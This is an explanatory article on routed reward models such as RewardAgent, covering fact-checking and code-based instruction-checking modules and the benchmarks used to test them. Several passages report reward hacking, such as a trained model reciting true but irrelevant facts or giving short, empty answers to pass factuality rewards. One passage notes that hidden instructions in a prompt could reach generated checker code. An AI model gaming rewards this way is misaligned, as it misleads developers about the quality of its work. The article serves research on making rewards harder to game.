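# Agentic reward models: routing responses to specialized verification modules

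## What a routed reward model is and why preference scores need checks

A reward model scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use these numbers to pick between candidate answers and to train language models to give better ones. Most reward models learn this scoring from people's choices between pairs of answers.

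A routed reward model, also called an agentic reward model, adds separate checks to that learned score. One component reads the prompt and selects the relevant checks, such as a search for factual errors or a short program that counts words. Another combines the results with the learned score into a single reward. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) named the approach in *Agentic Reward Modeling* and built a system called RewardAgent to test it.

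### How a reward model learns to score

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label on the better one. The labels usually come from human annotators, sometimes from another language model. To turn the labels into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability that an annotator picks response $y_1$ over response $y_2$ to the scores of the two:

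$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices the annotators made.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result, so a score of 4.5 has no meaning by itself. The formula also has no separate term for truth, so the effect on the score is the same whether annotators picked a response because it was accurate or because it was long and confident.

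Some reward models start from richer labels. ArmoRM, the reward model inside RewardAgent, was trained on 569,000 examples, each rated on some of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models*). A gate then reduces the separate ratings to one number. In a routed system, a model like this is the base reward model, and the checks supplement its score.

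### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change.

A second use of a reward model is to produce training data. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, labels the highest-scoring one "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected", and trains on the resulting pairs. A common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference copy of the model being trained. The reward model doesn't have to run during DPO, but any mistakes it made in scoring are already in the labels.

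In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new responses throughout training, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model can then learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking.

Best-of-n has a milder version of the same problem, because choosing the highest-scoring of 32 responses partly selects for inflated scores. Wang and colleagues ran best-of-n on five tasks with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and code. With some reward models, accuracy levelled off or fell as n grew.

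### What preference scores miss

Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem using a request for a biography of Qomolangma, the Tibetan name for Mount Everest, in at most 100 words. Response A is 132 words long and gives the wrong height, while Response B is 96 words long and gives the right one. B is better on both checkable points, but an ordinary reward model may well score A higher because it is longer and has a more appealing style.

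*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how often reward models score a correct response above a subtly wrong one, including when the wrong one has the more attractive style. In one example, about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, a reward model called URM gave 4.48 points to the correct answer, which named quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy that named entanglement instead. A longer version of the wrong answer, which added only a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66.

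The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four areas: chat, safety, mathematics and code. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong response in each of three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. "Normal" accuracy is measured on comparisons where both responses share a style, and "hard" accuracy on those where the wrong response is more detailed or more heavily formatted than the right one. Guessing would score 50% on either measure.

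On the chat prompts, which test for factual errors, Peng and colleagues found that ArmoRM reached 76.7% normal accuracy and 34.6% hard accuracy. So when style favoured the wrong answer, ArmoRM scored that answer higher about two times in three. INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters to ArmoRM's 8 billion, did worse, with 25.1% hard accuracy.

These comparisons are harsh because the concise correct chat answers average 40 tokens (word pieces), while the detailed wrong ones average 406. A reader might reasonably get more out of a full answer with one error than out of a single correct sentence. If so, the reward model has predicted human preference quite well while favoring a wrong answer, which is the problem with using preference as the whole reward. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue for judging responses in a fixed order, first on whether they follow the instruction,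 then on whether they are factually and logically correct, and only then on whether people like their style, so good style can't make up for a factual error.

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell an objectively correct response from a subtly wrong one, using 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, which keeps differences in style small. ArmoRM still scored only 51.9% on the knowledge pairs, about the same as random guessing, so style bias can't fully explain its errors.

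Annotators are part of the cause. Tan and colleagues point out that crowd workers under time pressure cannot reliably check difficult answers and may favor those that look plausible or are simply longer. In a dataset where several people rated the same responses from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues found that correctness ratings differed by at least two points for 42% of responses, compared with 43% for helpfulness, which is far more subjective. A reward model trained on such labels is unlikely to isolate factual accuracy.

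### How far newer reward models have closed the gap

The best reward models have improved a lot since ArmoRM came out in 2024. Wang and colleagues list ArmoRM at 67.7% overall on RM-Bench, while *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, at 92.8%. On JudgeBench the two score 53.2% and 80.0%. The overall RM-Bench score is an average over hard, normal and easy comparisons, and in the easy ones style favours the right answer. The Skywork model must therefore have got at least 78% of the hard comparisons right, even if it made no mistakes on the other two kinds. Evidently, preference training doesn't have to produce a reward model that is easily swayed by length and formatting.

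Results are more mixed on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a broader test. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The factuality category has 475 prompts and tests for hallucinations and other basic errors. The precise-instruction category has 160 prompts, each with an added constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". The table gives percentage scores from Malik and colleagues, except for GPT-4.1, whose scores appear in *VERA* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models as judges.

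| Model | Type | Factuality | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 84.6 | 66.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | reward model | 74.1 | 41.9 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | language model as judge | 87.2 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model as judge | 75.5 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | language model as judge | 82.7 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model as judge | 82.9 | 39.7 |

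With only 160 prompts, the standard error on the last column is around four points, so the order of its top two is uncertain, but the gap between the columns is clear. GPT-4.1 found the accurate response 83% of the time and the response that obeyed the constraint 40% of the time. Small judges do even worse. *VERA* reports about 31% on precise instructions for an 8-billion-parameter judge after ordinary training and 35% after the paper's own method. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

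The weak column is striking because Malik and colleagues produced its answer key by running short programs that test each constraint, then checking by hand that obeying it had not made the response worse in some other way. A reward system that ran the same programs would get nearly every item right. The hard part is working out from the prompt which program to run, and that is a much smaller task than learning from preference pairs to notice a stray letter u.

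Factuality has no such shortcut. Two language models labeled each response's accuracy, and the benchmark included only responses whose two labels matched. This excluded contested claims, which probably makes the factuality scores somewhat higher than they would be in ordinary use. Still, by 2025 there was a stronger case for adding a program that checks constraints than for adding a fact check.

### The general formula

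Peng and colleagues write the reward of a routed system as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \cdot r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \cdot a_i(x,y)$$

Each symbol corresponds to a part of the system:

- $r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)$ is the score from the base reward model.
- $a_i(x,y)$ is the result of verification module $i$, a component that tests one aspect of the response. Peng and colleagues call it a verification agent.
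- $A_x$ is the set of modules that run for prompt $x$. Choosing this set is the job of the router.
- $\lambda$ and $w_i$ are the weights on the base score and on each module's result. Setting them and adding everything up is the job of the judger.

The set $A_x$ depends on the prompt, not the response, so every response to a prompt goes through the same checks and the totals are comparable. A router that also used the responses could add a term to one response's total but not another's.

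Peng and colleagues use a router instead of running every module every time because unneeded modules waste computation and their errors can accumulate in the reward. A request for a poem contains no claims to look up, so a fact checker can only add noise. But the router can choose wrongly, which lowers RewardAgent's accuracy by a few points.

For the Everest prompt, the router should select the modules that check instructions and facts. The first is needed because the 100-word limit is a hard constraint, meaning a requirement that a program can test, and the second because a biography of a mountain contains many factual claims. If both modules work, response B gains on two terms of the sum. But ArmoRM may have given A a lead for its length and style, and if $\lambda$ times that lead exceeds B's gain from the checks, A still scores higher.

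### What RewardAgent gained

RewardAgent has only these two modules and uses ArmoRM as its base reward model. Peng and colleagues tested it on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench, a set of instruction-following pairs they built. The main version scored 72.5% overall, against 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. On the hard chat comparisons in RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 34.6%, well below chance, to 60.2%, moderately above it.

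The main version runs its router and modules on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini alone scored only 45.9% overall as a judge, so the combination did much better than either component alone. A version built on small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, reached 63.2%. But DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 69.1% as a judge without any modules, so a strong enough general judge could already come close to the main version's score in early 2025.

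RewardAgent's language models all date from 2024, and current ones would write better checking code and know more facts. A system built today would probably also replace the base reward model, ArmoRM, with something like Skywork-Reward-V2, which avoids most of ArmoRM's style errors on RM-Bench. The fact module would then have less to correct, and the larger gains would probably come from checking whether responses follow instructions.

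## Building a module that checks facts

RewardAgent's factuality module takes two responses to the same prompt, finds the claims they disagree on, and looks up only those. Peng and colleagues chose this design because existing fact-checkers look up every claim in a response, which takes too many searches for routine scoring.

### The four steps

A language model performs each step with a separate prompt. In the Qomolangma example, suppose response A gives the mountain's height as 8,488 metres and response B gives it as 8,848.

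1. Difference proposal: the model reads both responses and lists their most significant contradictions. Here the list has one entry, the height.
2. Query generation: the model reads the user's prompt and the list, then writes one query per entry, such as "Qomolangma height in metres".
3. Evidence generation: a search engine answers the queries (Peng and colleagues used Google results), or the language model answers them from its own knowledge. Either source should give about 8,849 metres.
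4. Verification: the model reads the evidence and both responses, and grades each response from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy. B might get a 9 and A a 4.

The last step grades the whole response, so a confident style can still influence the grade. The scale also needs care because the judger adds this grade to the base reward model's score. Peng and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 1, but their published prompt uses 1 to 10. When the responses don't contradict each other, the first step returns an empty list, and it makes sense to stop there and give both the same grade.

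The evidence step makes only one query per difference, even if the results don't settle the point. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to search up to three times before ruling on a claim. This raised joint accuracy, which covers both the verdict and the evidence, by up to 30 percentage points. Veri-R1 judges single claims rather than pairs of responses, but a builder could run a similar verifier on each difference.

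### Checking every claim instead

The older approach splits a response into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them all. A well-known version is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE rewrites each fact to make sense by itself ("it is 8,848 metres high" becomes "Qomolangma is 8,848 metres high"), drops facts irrelevant to the prompt, and checks the rest against web search results.

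*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) adapts SAFE to pairs of responses. It leaves out the relevance step; instead, a final language model reads both responses and a list of each one's facts, marked true or false, and decides which facts matter.

If two responses make 20 claims each, agreeing on 18 and conflicting on two, RewardAgent needs two searches and three language-model calls. The tool of Findeis and colleagues would need 40 searches at one per claim, or up to 120 at its default limit of three. It would also make at least 82 language-model calls, one to split each response and two for each claim. Part of the gap comes from looking up shared claims twice. A tool that recognised the duplicates would still have 22 distinct claims to check, which at one search each is 11 times as many searches as RewardAgent.

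*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) speeds up full checking by running the calls of VeriScore, a newer tool of this kind, in parallel. This cuts the time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds but doesn't reduce the number of claims to check. *EAVer* (2026) reduces the number of searches. Its verifier handles a whole response in one continuous process, so related claims can share evidence, and it needs about a fifth as many searches as the most efficient system it was compared with.

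Full checking helps a weak judge. Findeis and colleagues took 100 pairs of long factual answers and planted one to three errors in one answer of each pair. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate answer 63% of the time, and adding the fact-checking tool raised this to 81%. But a more elaborate prompt, in which GPT-4o first wrote its own answer, reached 78% without searching, and the tool raised that only to 80%, a difference of two pairs. A better judging prompt is therefore worth trying before building a fact module.

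The verdicts on individual claims are also noisier than the method's thoroughness suggests. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Where the two people agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support for it.

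At 84% accuracy, about three of the 20 verdicts on each response would be wrong, which is more than the two claims on which the responses differ. Errors on shared claims should cancel out, but they may not if the wording or search results vary between the two checks. Checking only the differences avoids this problem, so the pairwise design is more accurate as well as requiring fewer checks.

### What a pairwise check misses

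Suppose both biographies date the first ascent of Qomolangma to 1954 instead of 1953. The first step finds no disagreement, so the module never looks up the date. The missed error doesn't affect the choice between the two, because they are equally wrong on that point, but a developer who wants to know whether the winner is good enough to show to a user won't learn about it. Training on this preference pair won't discourage the error either, because both responses contain it.

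Because the first prompt is worded as a request for contradictions, the module can also miss invented details that appear in only one response. If A adds an invented story about a weather station on the summit and B doesn't mention one, the two don't contradict each other, and a model that follows the prompt literally will leave the story off the list. Invented detail is a common form of hallucination, and the base reward model may well score A higher for it.

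The obvious fix is to also ask for claims that appear in only one response. This adds little work when the responses are similar. But in the hard chat comparisons of RM-Bench, the wrong answer can be ten times as long as the right one, so most of its claims would have no counterpart and the module would check nearly every claim.

### With 32 candidates

Peng and colleagues describe the factuality module only for pairs of responses, although they also used RewardAgent to choose among 32. Extending the module to more than two responses isn't automatic, because the grade it gives a response also depends on the other response in the pair. The same response might get a 9 in one pair and a 6 in another, whereas their general formula writes a module's result as $a_i(x,y)$, which depends only on the prompt and one response.

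Comparing every pair of 32 responses takes 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 31. The table shows the number of searches, assuming 20 claims per response and two differences per pair.

| Method | 2 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim, one search each | 40 | 640 |
| Every claim, three searches each | 120 | 1,920 |
| Differences only, all pairs | 2 | 992 |
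| Differences only, knockout | 2 | 62 |

Comparing all pairs takes more work than searching once per claim when there are more than 21 candidates. Storing search results would avoid many repeat searches, since 32 answers to one prompt will often disagree about the same few facts, but comparing every pair of those answers would still take 496 rounds of comparison.

The knockout takes only 31 comparisons, but it produces only a winner. It doesn't put the other 31 responses on a common scale, so it can't identify the worst one, which a developer needs when building pairs for DPO. Comparing each candidate with one fixed reference response also takes 31 comparisons and gives somewhat more comparable grades, but it misses any error that a candidate shares with the reference.

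Another option is to show the model several candidates at once, but their order can then affect its judgement. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, had models pick the most factual of four responses, without search, on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.4 was right 86.0% of the time when it saw the candidates in one order, and 91.3% when the researchers combined its judgements over seven orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 86.3% to 89.7%. Repeating the same order gave no reliable gain, so the improvement came from the shuffling. RewardAgent's verification step also presents responses one after the other, so running it a second time with A and B swapped would be a simple precaution.

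### How much the module adds

To measure the module's contribution, Peng and colleagues kept the rest of the system and replaced the module with a single step in which the same language model scores the response directly. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench.

On RM-Bench, adding a plain GPT-4o mini score to ArmoRM didn't improve on the 55.7% that ArmoRM averages alone. The full module gained 19 points over that plain score with the same language model and no outside information, since the main version of RewardAgent gets its evidence from GPT-4o mini itself. GPT-4o mini could evidently supply many of the relevant facts but didn't apply them when it graded a whole response. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the two responses side by side and how much came from the later steps.

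The JudgeBench drop is harder to interpret. When Peng and colleagues also replaced the instruction-following module with a plain score, accuracy rose back to 58.8%. So some of the drop to 52.9% may come from running instruction checks on knowledge questions, or from chance, because the knowledge part of JudgeBench has only 154 pairs.

With Llama 3 8B as the language model, the module raised the score on RM-Bench from 51.9% to 66.4%, but on JudgeBench only from 51.6% to 52.9%. JudgeBench draws on difficult exam questions, and splitting the work into steps doesn't help much if the model can't answer the queries it writes.

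### Search or the model's own knowledge

Replacing the model's own knowledge with live Google search gave mixed results. On JudgeBench, it lowered the GPT-4o mini version's score from 68.2% to 60.7% but raised the Llama version's from 52.9% to 55.2%. On RM-Bench, it made both versions slightly worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may have contained noise or irrelevant information, and they leave a detailed analysis to future work.

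A weaker model would plausibly gain more from search, but the Llama improvement amounts to three or four pairs. The same switch also moved the GPT-4o mini version from 69.2% to 80.5% on one part of IFBench, which tests instruction following, so some of these changes are probably chance. It is safer to conclude that search didn't clearly help on these benchmarks, where most of the facts are old and well documented. A model's own knowledge can't replace search for events after its training data ends.

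### Newer fact checks

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) kept the pairwise comparison but trained a model to do the searching. The model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reads two long responses, chooses what to look up in Wikipedia, arXiv or the medical database PubMed, and picks the better response. It was trained on 27,000 synthetic pairs. For each pair, a language model answered the same question with and without a source document, and the answer written with the document counts as the better one.

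On new pairs made the same way, OpenReward was right 91.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 54.1% without search and 62.8% with it, so search did help an untrained judge here. When Hu and colleagues trained RM-R1, a reward model that doesn't search, on the same training data, it rose from 54.2% to 68.0%, so the data account for part of OpenReward's lead. The remaining 23-point gap is a good sign for learned searching, though a model that finds the original document can choose the response that resembles it. On two general benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, against 78.1% for RRM-7B, a reasoning reward model of the same size that doesn't search.

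OpenReward's training rewarded the model for a correct verdict and added a bonus for choosing the right search tool, but only when the verdict was correct. Without the bonus, the model stopped searching and guessed. When it could earn the bonus even with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) drop both the pairing and the splitting into claims. They search once per prompt, before training starts, and store up to ten web pages. For each response, a retrieval program picks the eight most relevant passages, and a language model checks the whole response against them in one pass. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

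The binary reward was two to four times as fast to compute as VeriScore and gave better training results. Training with it cut the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while training with VeriScore cut it to 40.6%. The difference in general quality was larger. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares chat answers, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore.

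A reward that counts true claims is easy to exploit. In early experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. The researchers added a relevance term to prevent this and reported that the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points. Amatya and colleagues found much smaller effects when they retrained with this reward, using a tenth of the original training steps, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. They also tested four other factuality methods, and none substantially improved on the untrained model on a common benchmark. They did not test the binary reward, so the evidence for it still comes from its developers' own evaluation.

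The binary check is attractive for a routed system because it scores each response separately, so 32 candidates need one search and 32 verification calls. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues found their pages by searching with a reference answer, while a live system would have to search with the prompt. The check also treats one error the same as ten, so if every candidate contains a mistake, the base reward model decides alone. A response that makes no claims always passes, and when the training penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the trained model exploited this by giving short, uninformative answers.

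## Building a module that checks instructions with code

RewardAgent's second module tests whether a response obeys the hard constraints in a prompt, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A language model writes a short Python program for each constraint, and the module runs the programs on the response. The programs depend only on the prompt, so a developer can generate them once and run them on all 32 candidates with almost no extra computation. The module also grades each response separately, which avoids the factuality module's difficulty with comparing more than two responses.

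### From prompt to score

First, a language model reads the prompt and lists its constraints, giving each a named checker. For the Everest biography, the list would have one line, such as "NumberOfWordsChecker: at most 100 words". Peng and colleagues instruct the model to list only constraints the prompt states explicitly, not the task itself or unstated expectations about style.

For each line, the model then writes a function that takes the response as text and returns True or False. A checker for the word limit can be very short:

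```python
def check_following(response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 100
```

Here `split()` cuts the text at every space and line break, and `len` counts the pieces. Response A has 132 words, so the function returns False and A scores 0. Response B has 96 words and scores 1. If a function crashes, the module sends the error message and the code back to the model, which writes a corrected version.

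The module's final score is the average over all the constraints, so each one counts for less as the list grows. Suppose the prompt had also asked for the word "Himalayas" and banned commas, and both responses had complied. A would score 2/3 and B would score 1, so the gap between them would shrink from 1 to 1/3. The score also doesn't reflect the size of a violation, so a response of 101 words gets the same 0 as one of 300.

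### Where the code goes wrong

Some failures happen before the model writes any code. The model may leave an implicit constraint off its list, such as the length limit in "Keep it short enough for a postcard", and the module then won't penalize a response that breaks it. The model can also mistake the scope of a constraint. If the user asks for a title followed by a biography of at most 100 words, the function above counts the title too, so a biography of exactly 100 words fails.

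Code can also run without errors and test the wrong thing. In the worked example that Peng and colleagues give the model, "Do not use any commas" appears under the name ForbiddenWordsChecker. A model could mistakenly write a function that searches for the word "commas", which would pass almost every response. The repair step wouldn't catch this, because it reacts only to crashes. The function above has a similar flaw. It works for English but would count a whole Chinese paragraph as one word, because Chinese has no spaces between words.

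Even in English, the result depends on what counts as a word. Suppose response B arranges its 96 words as five bullet points, each starting with a hyphen. `split()` counts the hyphens as words, bringing the total to 101, so B fails. Another common method counts unbroken runs of letters and digits, which ignores the hyphens but splits "8,849" and "Everest's" into two words each. Both rules are defensible, so the score of a response near the limit depends on which one the model happened to write.

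Standard benchmarks have the same difficulty. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following with 25 types of checkable constraint, has both a strict and a loose score. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after its first or last line and some formatting marks are removed, so an opening such as "Sure, here is your biography" need not cause a failure. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of RewardAgent's developers, reports 79.9% strict and 84.8% loose for GPT-4o, so about five points depend on the cleaning rule.

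In the same paper, Qwen2.5-72B wrote checkers for the length, format and keyword constraints in 22,000 training prompts, and the researchers found "nearly no errors" when they inspected the code by hand. But they had generated the constraints as separate items, so Qwen didn't have to find them in a user's paragraph. For simple constraints, extracting them incorrectly is probably a bigger risk than writing faulty code.

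Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, limit what the model can do at each step. The model first records each constraint in a fixed format, choosing from permitted types such as word count, required keyword or opening text. It then turns the record into code. The system runs each new checker once on a test response. If the checker fails to run, the model rewrites it up to three times, and the system discards it if it still fails.

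This test shows that the code runs, but not that it checks the right thing. A builder could also ask a model for one response that should pass and one that should fail, then discard any checker that misjudges either.

The fixed format also reduces a security risk. A user's prompt could contain hidden instructions that end up in the generated code. RewardAgent's coding prompt forbids input and output operations, but the model may still generate them, so the code should run in a sandbox with a time limit.

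When a checker crashes during scoring, Weng and colleagues retry it and, if it still fails, count the constraint as violated. This can penalise a good response for a bug in the checker. Dropping that checker for every response to the prompt would be fairer.

### IFBench and the ablation

Peng and colleagues built IFBench to test this module. They started from 500 short user requests and had GPT-4o write constraints in five categories: content, style, length, keywords and format. GPT-4o picked three to five constraints for each request and worked them into the wording as one or two sentences. GPT-4o then removed prompts that contradicted themselves, which left 444.

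GPT-4o then wrote eight responses to each prompt. Each IFBench pair has one response that satisfies every constraint and another that breaks at least one. Peng and colleagues call the pairs simple, normal or hard, according to how many constraints the worse response breaks. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each system preferred the better response. The ArmoRM average in the last row can be calculated from the other three.

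| Constraints broken | Pairs | ArmoRM alone | RewardAgent (GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more (simple) | 47 | 72.3 | 78.7 |
| Two (normal) | 133 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| One (hard) | 264 | 59.5 | 78.0 |
| All pairs | 444 | 62.8 | 75.5 |

Most of the gain comes from pairs with a single violation, where ArmoRM is weakest. RewardAgent does worse when the response breaks two constraints than when it breaks one, which is odd because two violations should be easier to catch. With 133 pairs in that group, chance could explain part of the difference.

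When Peng and colleagues replaced the module with a plain GPT-4o mini score, accuracy on IFBench fell from 75.5% to 60.4%, a loss of about 67 pairs. ArmoRM alone gets 62.8%, so the plain score didn't help. The version built on open models, which uses Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to write the checkers, fell from 66.9% to 57.2%. Replacing the factuality module in the same way lowered the GPT-4o mini version's accuracy by only about two points.

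The labels deserve some caution because Peng and colleagues chose the better response by "automated verification", which for style and content presumably means a language model's judgement. GPT-4o also wrote every prompt and response, so the constraints may be tidier than those real users write.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different benchmark, also called IFBench, from the Allen Institute for AI. It tests language models rather than reward models, and has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, with hand-written checkers. Later papers use the name for either benchmark. The VerIF paper tests on the pairs, while Weng and colleagues report scores on the Allen Institute's prompts.

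### Soft constraints

Code can't check whether a response is friendly or suits a beginner. RewardAgent leaves such soft constraints to the base reward model, which was never trained to check them one by one. VerIF uses code to check length, format and keyword constraints, and uses QwQ-32B, a language model that reasons at length before answering, to judge all other constraints.

Before training with this method, Peng and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on the 444 pairs. The first two columns of results cover pairs in which the worse response broke only hard or only soft constraints.

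| Method | Only hard broken | Only soft broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Many of these figures look too low, since random guessing would score 50% on pairs. This is probably because ties count as errors. If two responses obey all the hard constraints, the code gives them equal scores, and the method fails to pick the better one. RewardAgent rarely has this problem because ArmoRM's score breaks the tie, so RewardAgent's 75.5% isn't comparable with the figures in this table.

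QwQ-32B did worst on keyword and length constraints, which require counting, and the code was nearly useless on soft ones. Combining the two matched the better method in each column. But the combination missed more than half of the pairs that differed only in soft constraints, so adding a reasoning model only partly solves the problem.

During training, VerIF scores each response 1 or 0 on the hard constraints as a group and 1 or 0 on the soft ones, then averages the two scores. QwQ-32B checks all the soft constraints at once, which saves computation. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the strict IFEval score of Tülu 3 SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, from 68.4% to 84.5%. Dropping either the code or the language model made the results notably worse. Peng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ-32B's outputs. It worked about as well as QwQ-32B in training,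 so the soft checks need not take a lot of computation.

All-or-nothing scoring is less suited to choosing among candidates. With six hard constraints, a response that breaks one gets the same score as a response that breaks all six. RewardAgent averages the scores across constraints, so the response that breaks only one scores higher.

### How IFDecorator sorts constraints

VerIF sorts constraints by category, sending length, format and keyword constraints to code and the rest to the language model. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a system for training models to follow instructions, classifies each constraint individually. A language model splits the prompt into the task, the constraints and any input text. For each constraint, it then writes out its reasoning, describes how to verify the constraint, and labels it hard or soft.

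A constraint is hard if a script or pattern match could check whether a response meets it, and soft otherwise. "Exactly 100 words" and "three bullet points" are hard, while an emotional tone is soft. It is sensible to ask the model for the verification method before the label, because being unable to describe a test is a reason to label the constraint soft.

Scripts check the hard constraints. For each soft constraint, a language model writes a checklist of yes/no questions, and a judge answers them for each response. For a constraint such as "write for a ten-year-old", the questions might be "Does the response explain technical terms?" and "Does it keep its sentences short?" The response earns the reward only if it passes every script and every question.

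When Guo and colleagues replaced the checklists with a single question, the IFEval score of their trained 7-billion-parameter model fell from 83.7% to 79.5%, and its average on 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.2% to 64.0%.

Guo and colleagues also generated eight responses to each training prompt and removed prompts that none of the eight satisfied. They did this to discard tasks that were too difficult or contradictory, but it would also catch a checker that wrongly rejects every response. A routed system that scores 32 candidates can run the same test without extra work. A checker that rejects all 32 can't affect their ranking, but the developer should probably inspect it.

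Soft constraints seem to outnumber hard ones. The VerIF training prompts contain 6.2 constraints on average, but when Weng and colleagues ran their extractor on about 5,000 of these prompts, it found only 1.78 per prompt that code could check. The extractor may have missed some, but a module that handles only hard constraints may still leave most of the user's constraints to other parts of the system.

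### How reliably language models judge single constraints

Soft constraints need a judge, and splitting the prompt into single constraints doesn't make the judge reliable. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh et al., 2026) tested this on 141 instructions with 653 constraints in total. A small model wrote a response to each instruction, and human annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", depending on how well the response met it. For example, one instruction was to write two sentences without the letter "e", and the response included "A fox hops near a lone tree".

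The judges assigned the correct label to between 77% and 86% of the constraints. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 85%, because 555 of the 653 constraints have that label. Only three of the 11 configurations did better than this baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 85.8%.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies each label and gives the three labels equal weight. A judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.31. The judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest, so they did detect some violations. They were weakest on "partial" cases, which most of them labelled "yes" more often than "partial". In a reward system, this leniency would give a response that only half meets a constraint the same full marks as one that meets it completely.

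Verdicts also changed from run to run. When Lee and colleagues ran the evaluation five times with ordinary random sampling, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label at least once on 2.9% of constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 35.4%. Letting Haiku reason before answering improved its macro-F1 slightly but raised the share of unstable labels to 14.1%. A program gives the same answer every time, which is a good reason to use code wherever a constraint allows it, even for checks a strong judge could usually get right, such as word counts.

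### What code adds to a strong judge

Weng and colleagues measured how much code checks add to a reward that is already good. Their system gives each response up to three scores between 0 and 1. One comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that GPT-5 writes for each prompt. Another is a language model's overall grade, and the third is the share of code checks that the response passes. In the tests on existing responses, the reward is the plain average of the scores.

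To test reliability directly, the researchers picked 100 prompts from the VerIF training data and generated 16 responses to each. They kept only those prompts where some responses passed more code checks than others. They then scored each set of responses ten times with the code score and ten times without it.

With code checks, the top-ranked response satisfied every checkable constraint 69.5% of the time, up from 48.0%. The researchers also used two measures of error:

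- Constraint-discordant inversion is how often the reward ranks a response above another that passes more code checks. It fell from 14.8% to 3.1%.
- Advantage sign flip is how often a response moves between above and below the average of its group when the system scores the group again. It fell from 18.6% to 11.8%. In reinforcement learning, a flip reverses whether training encourages or discourages the response.

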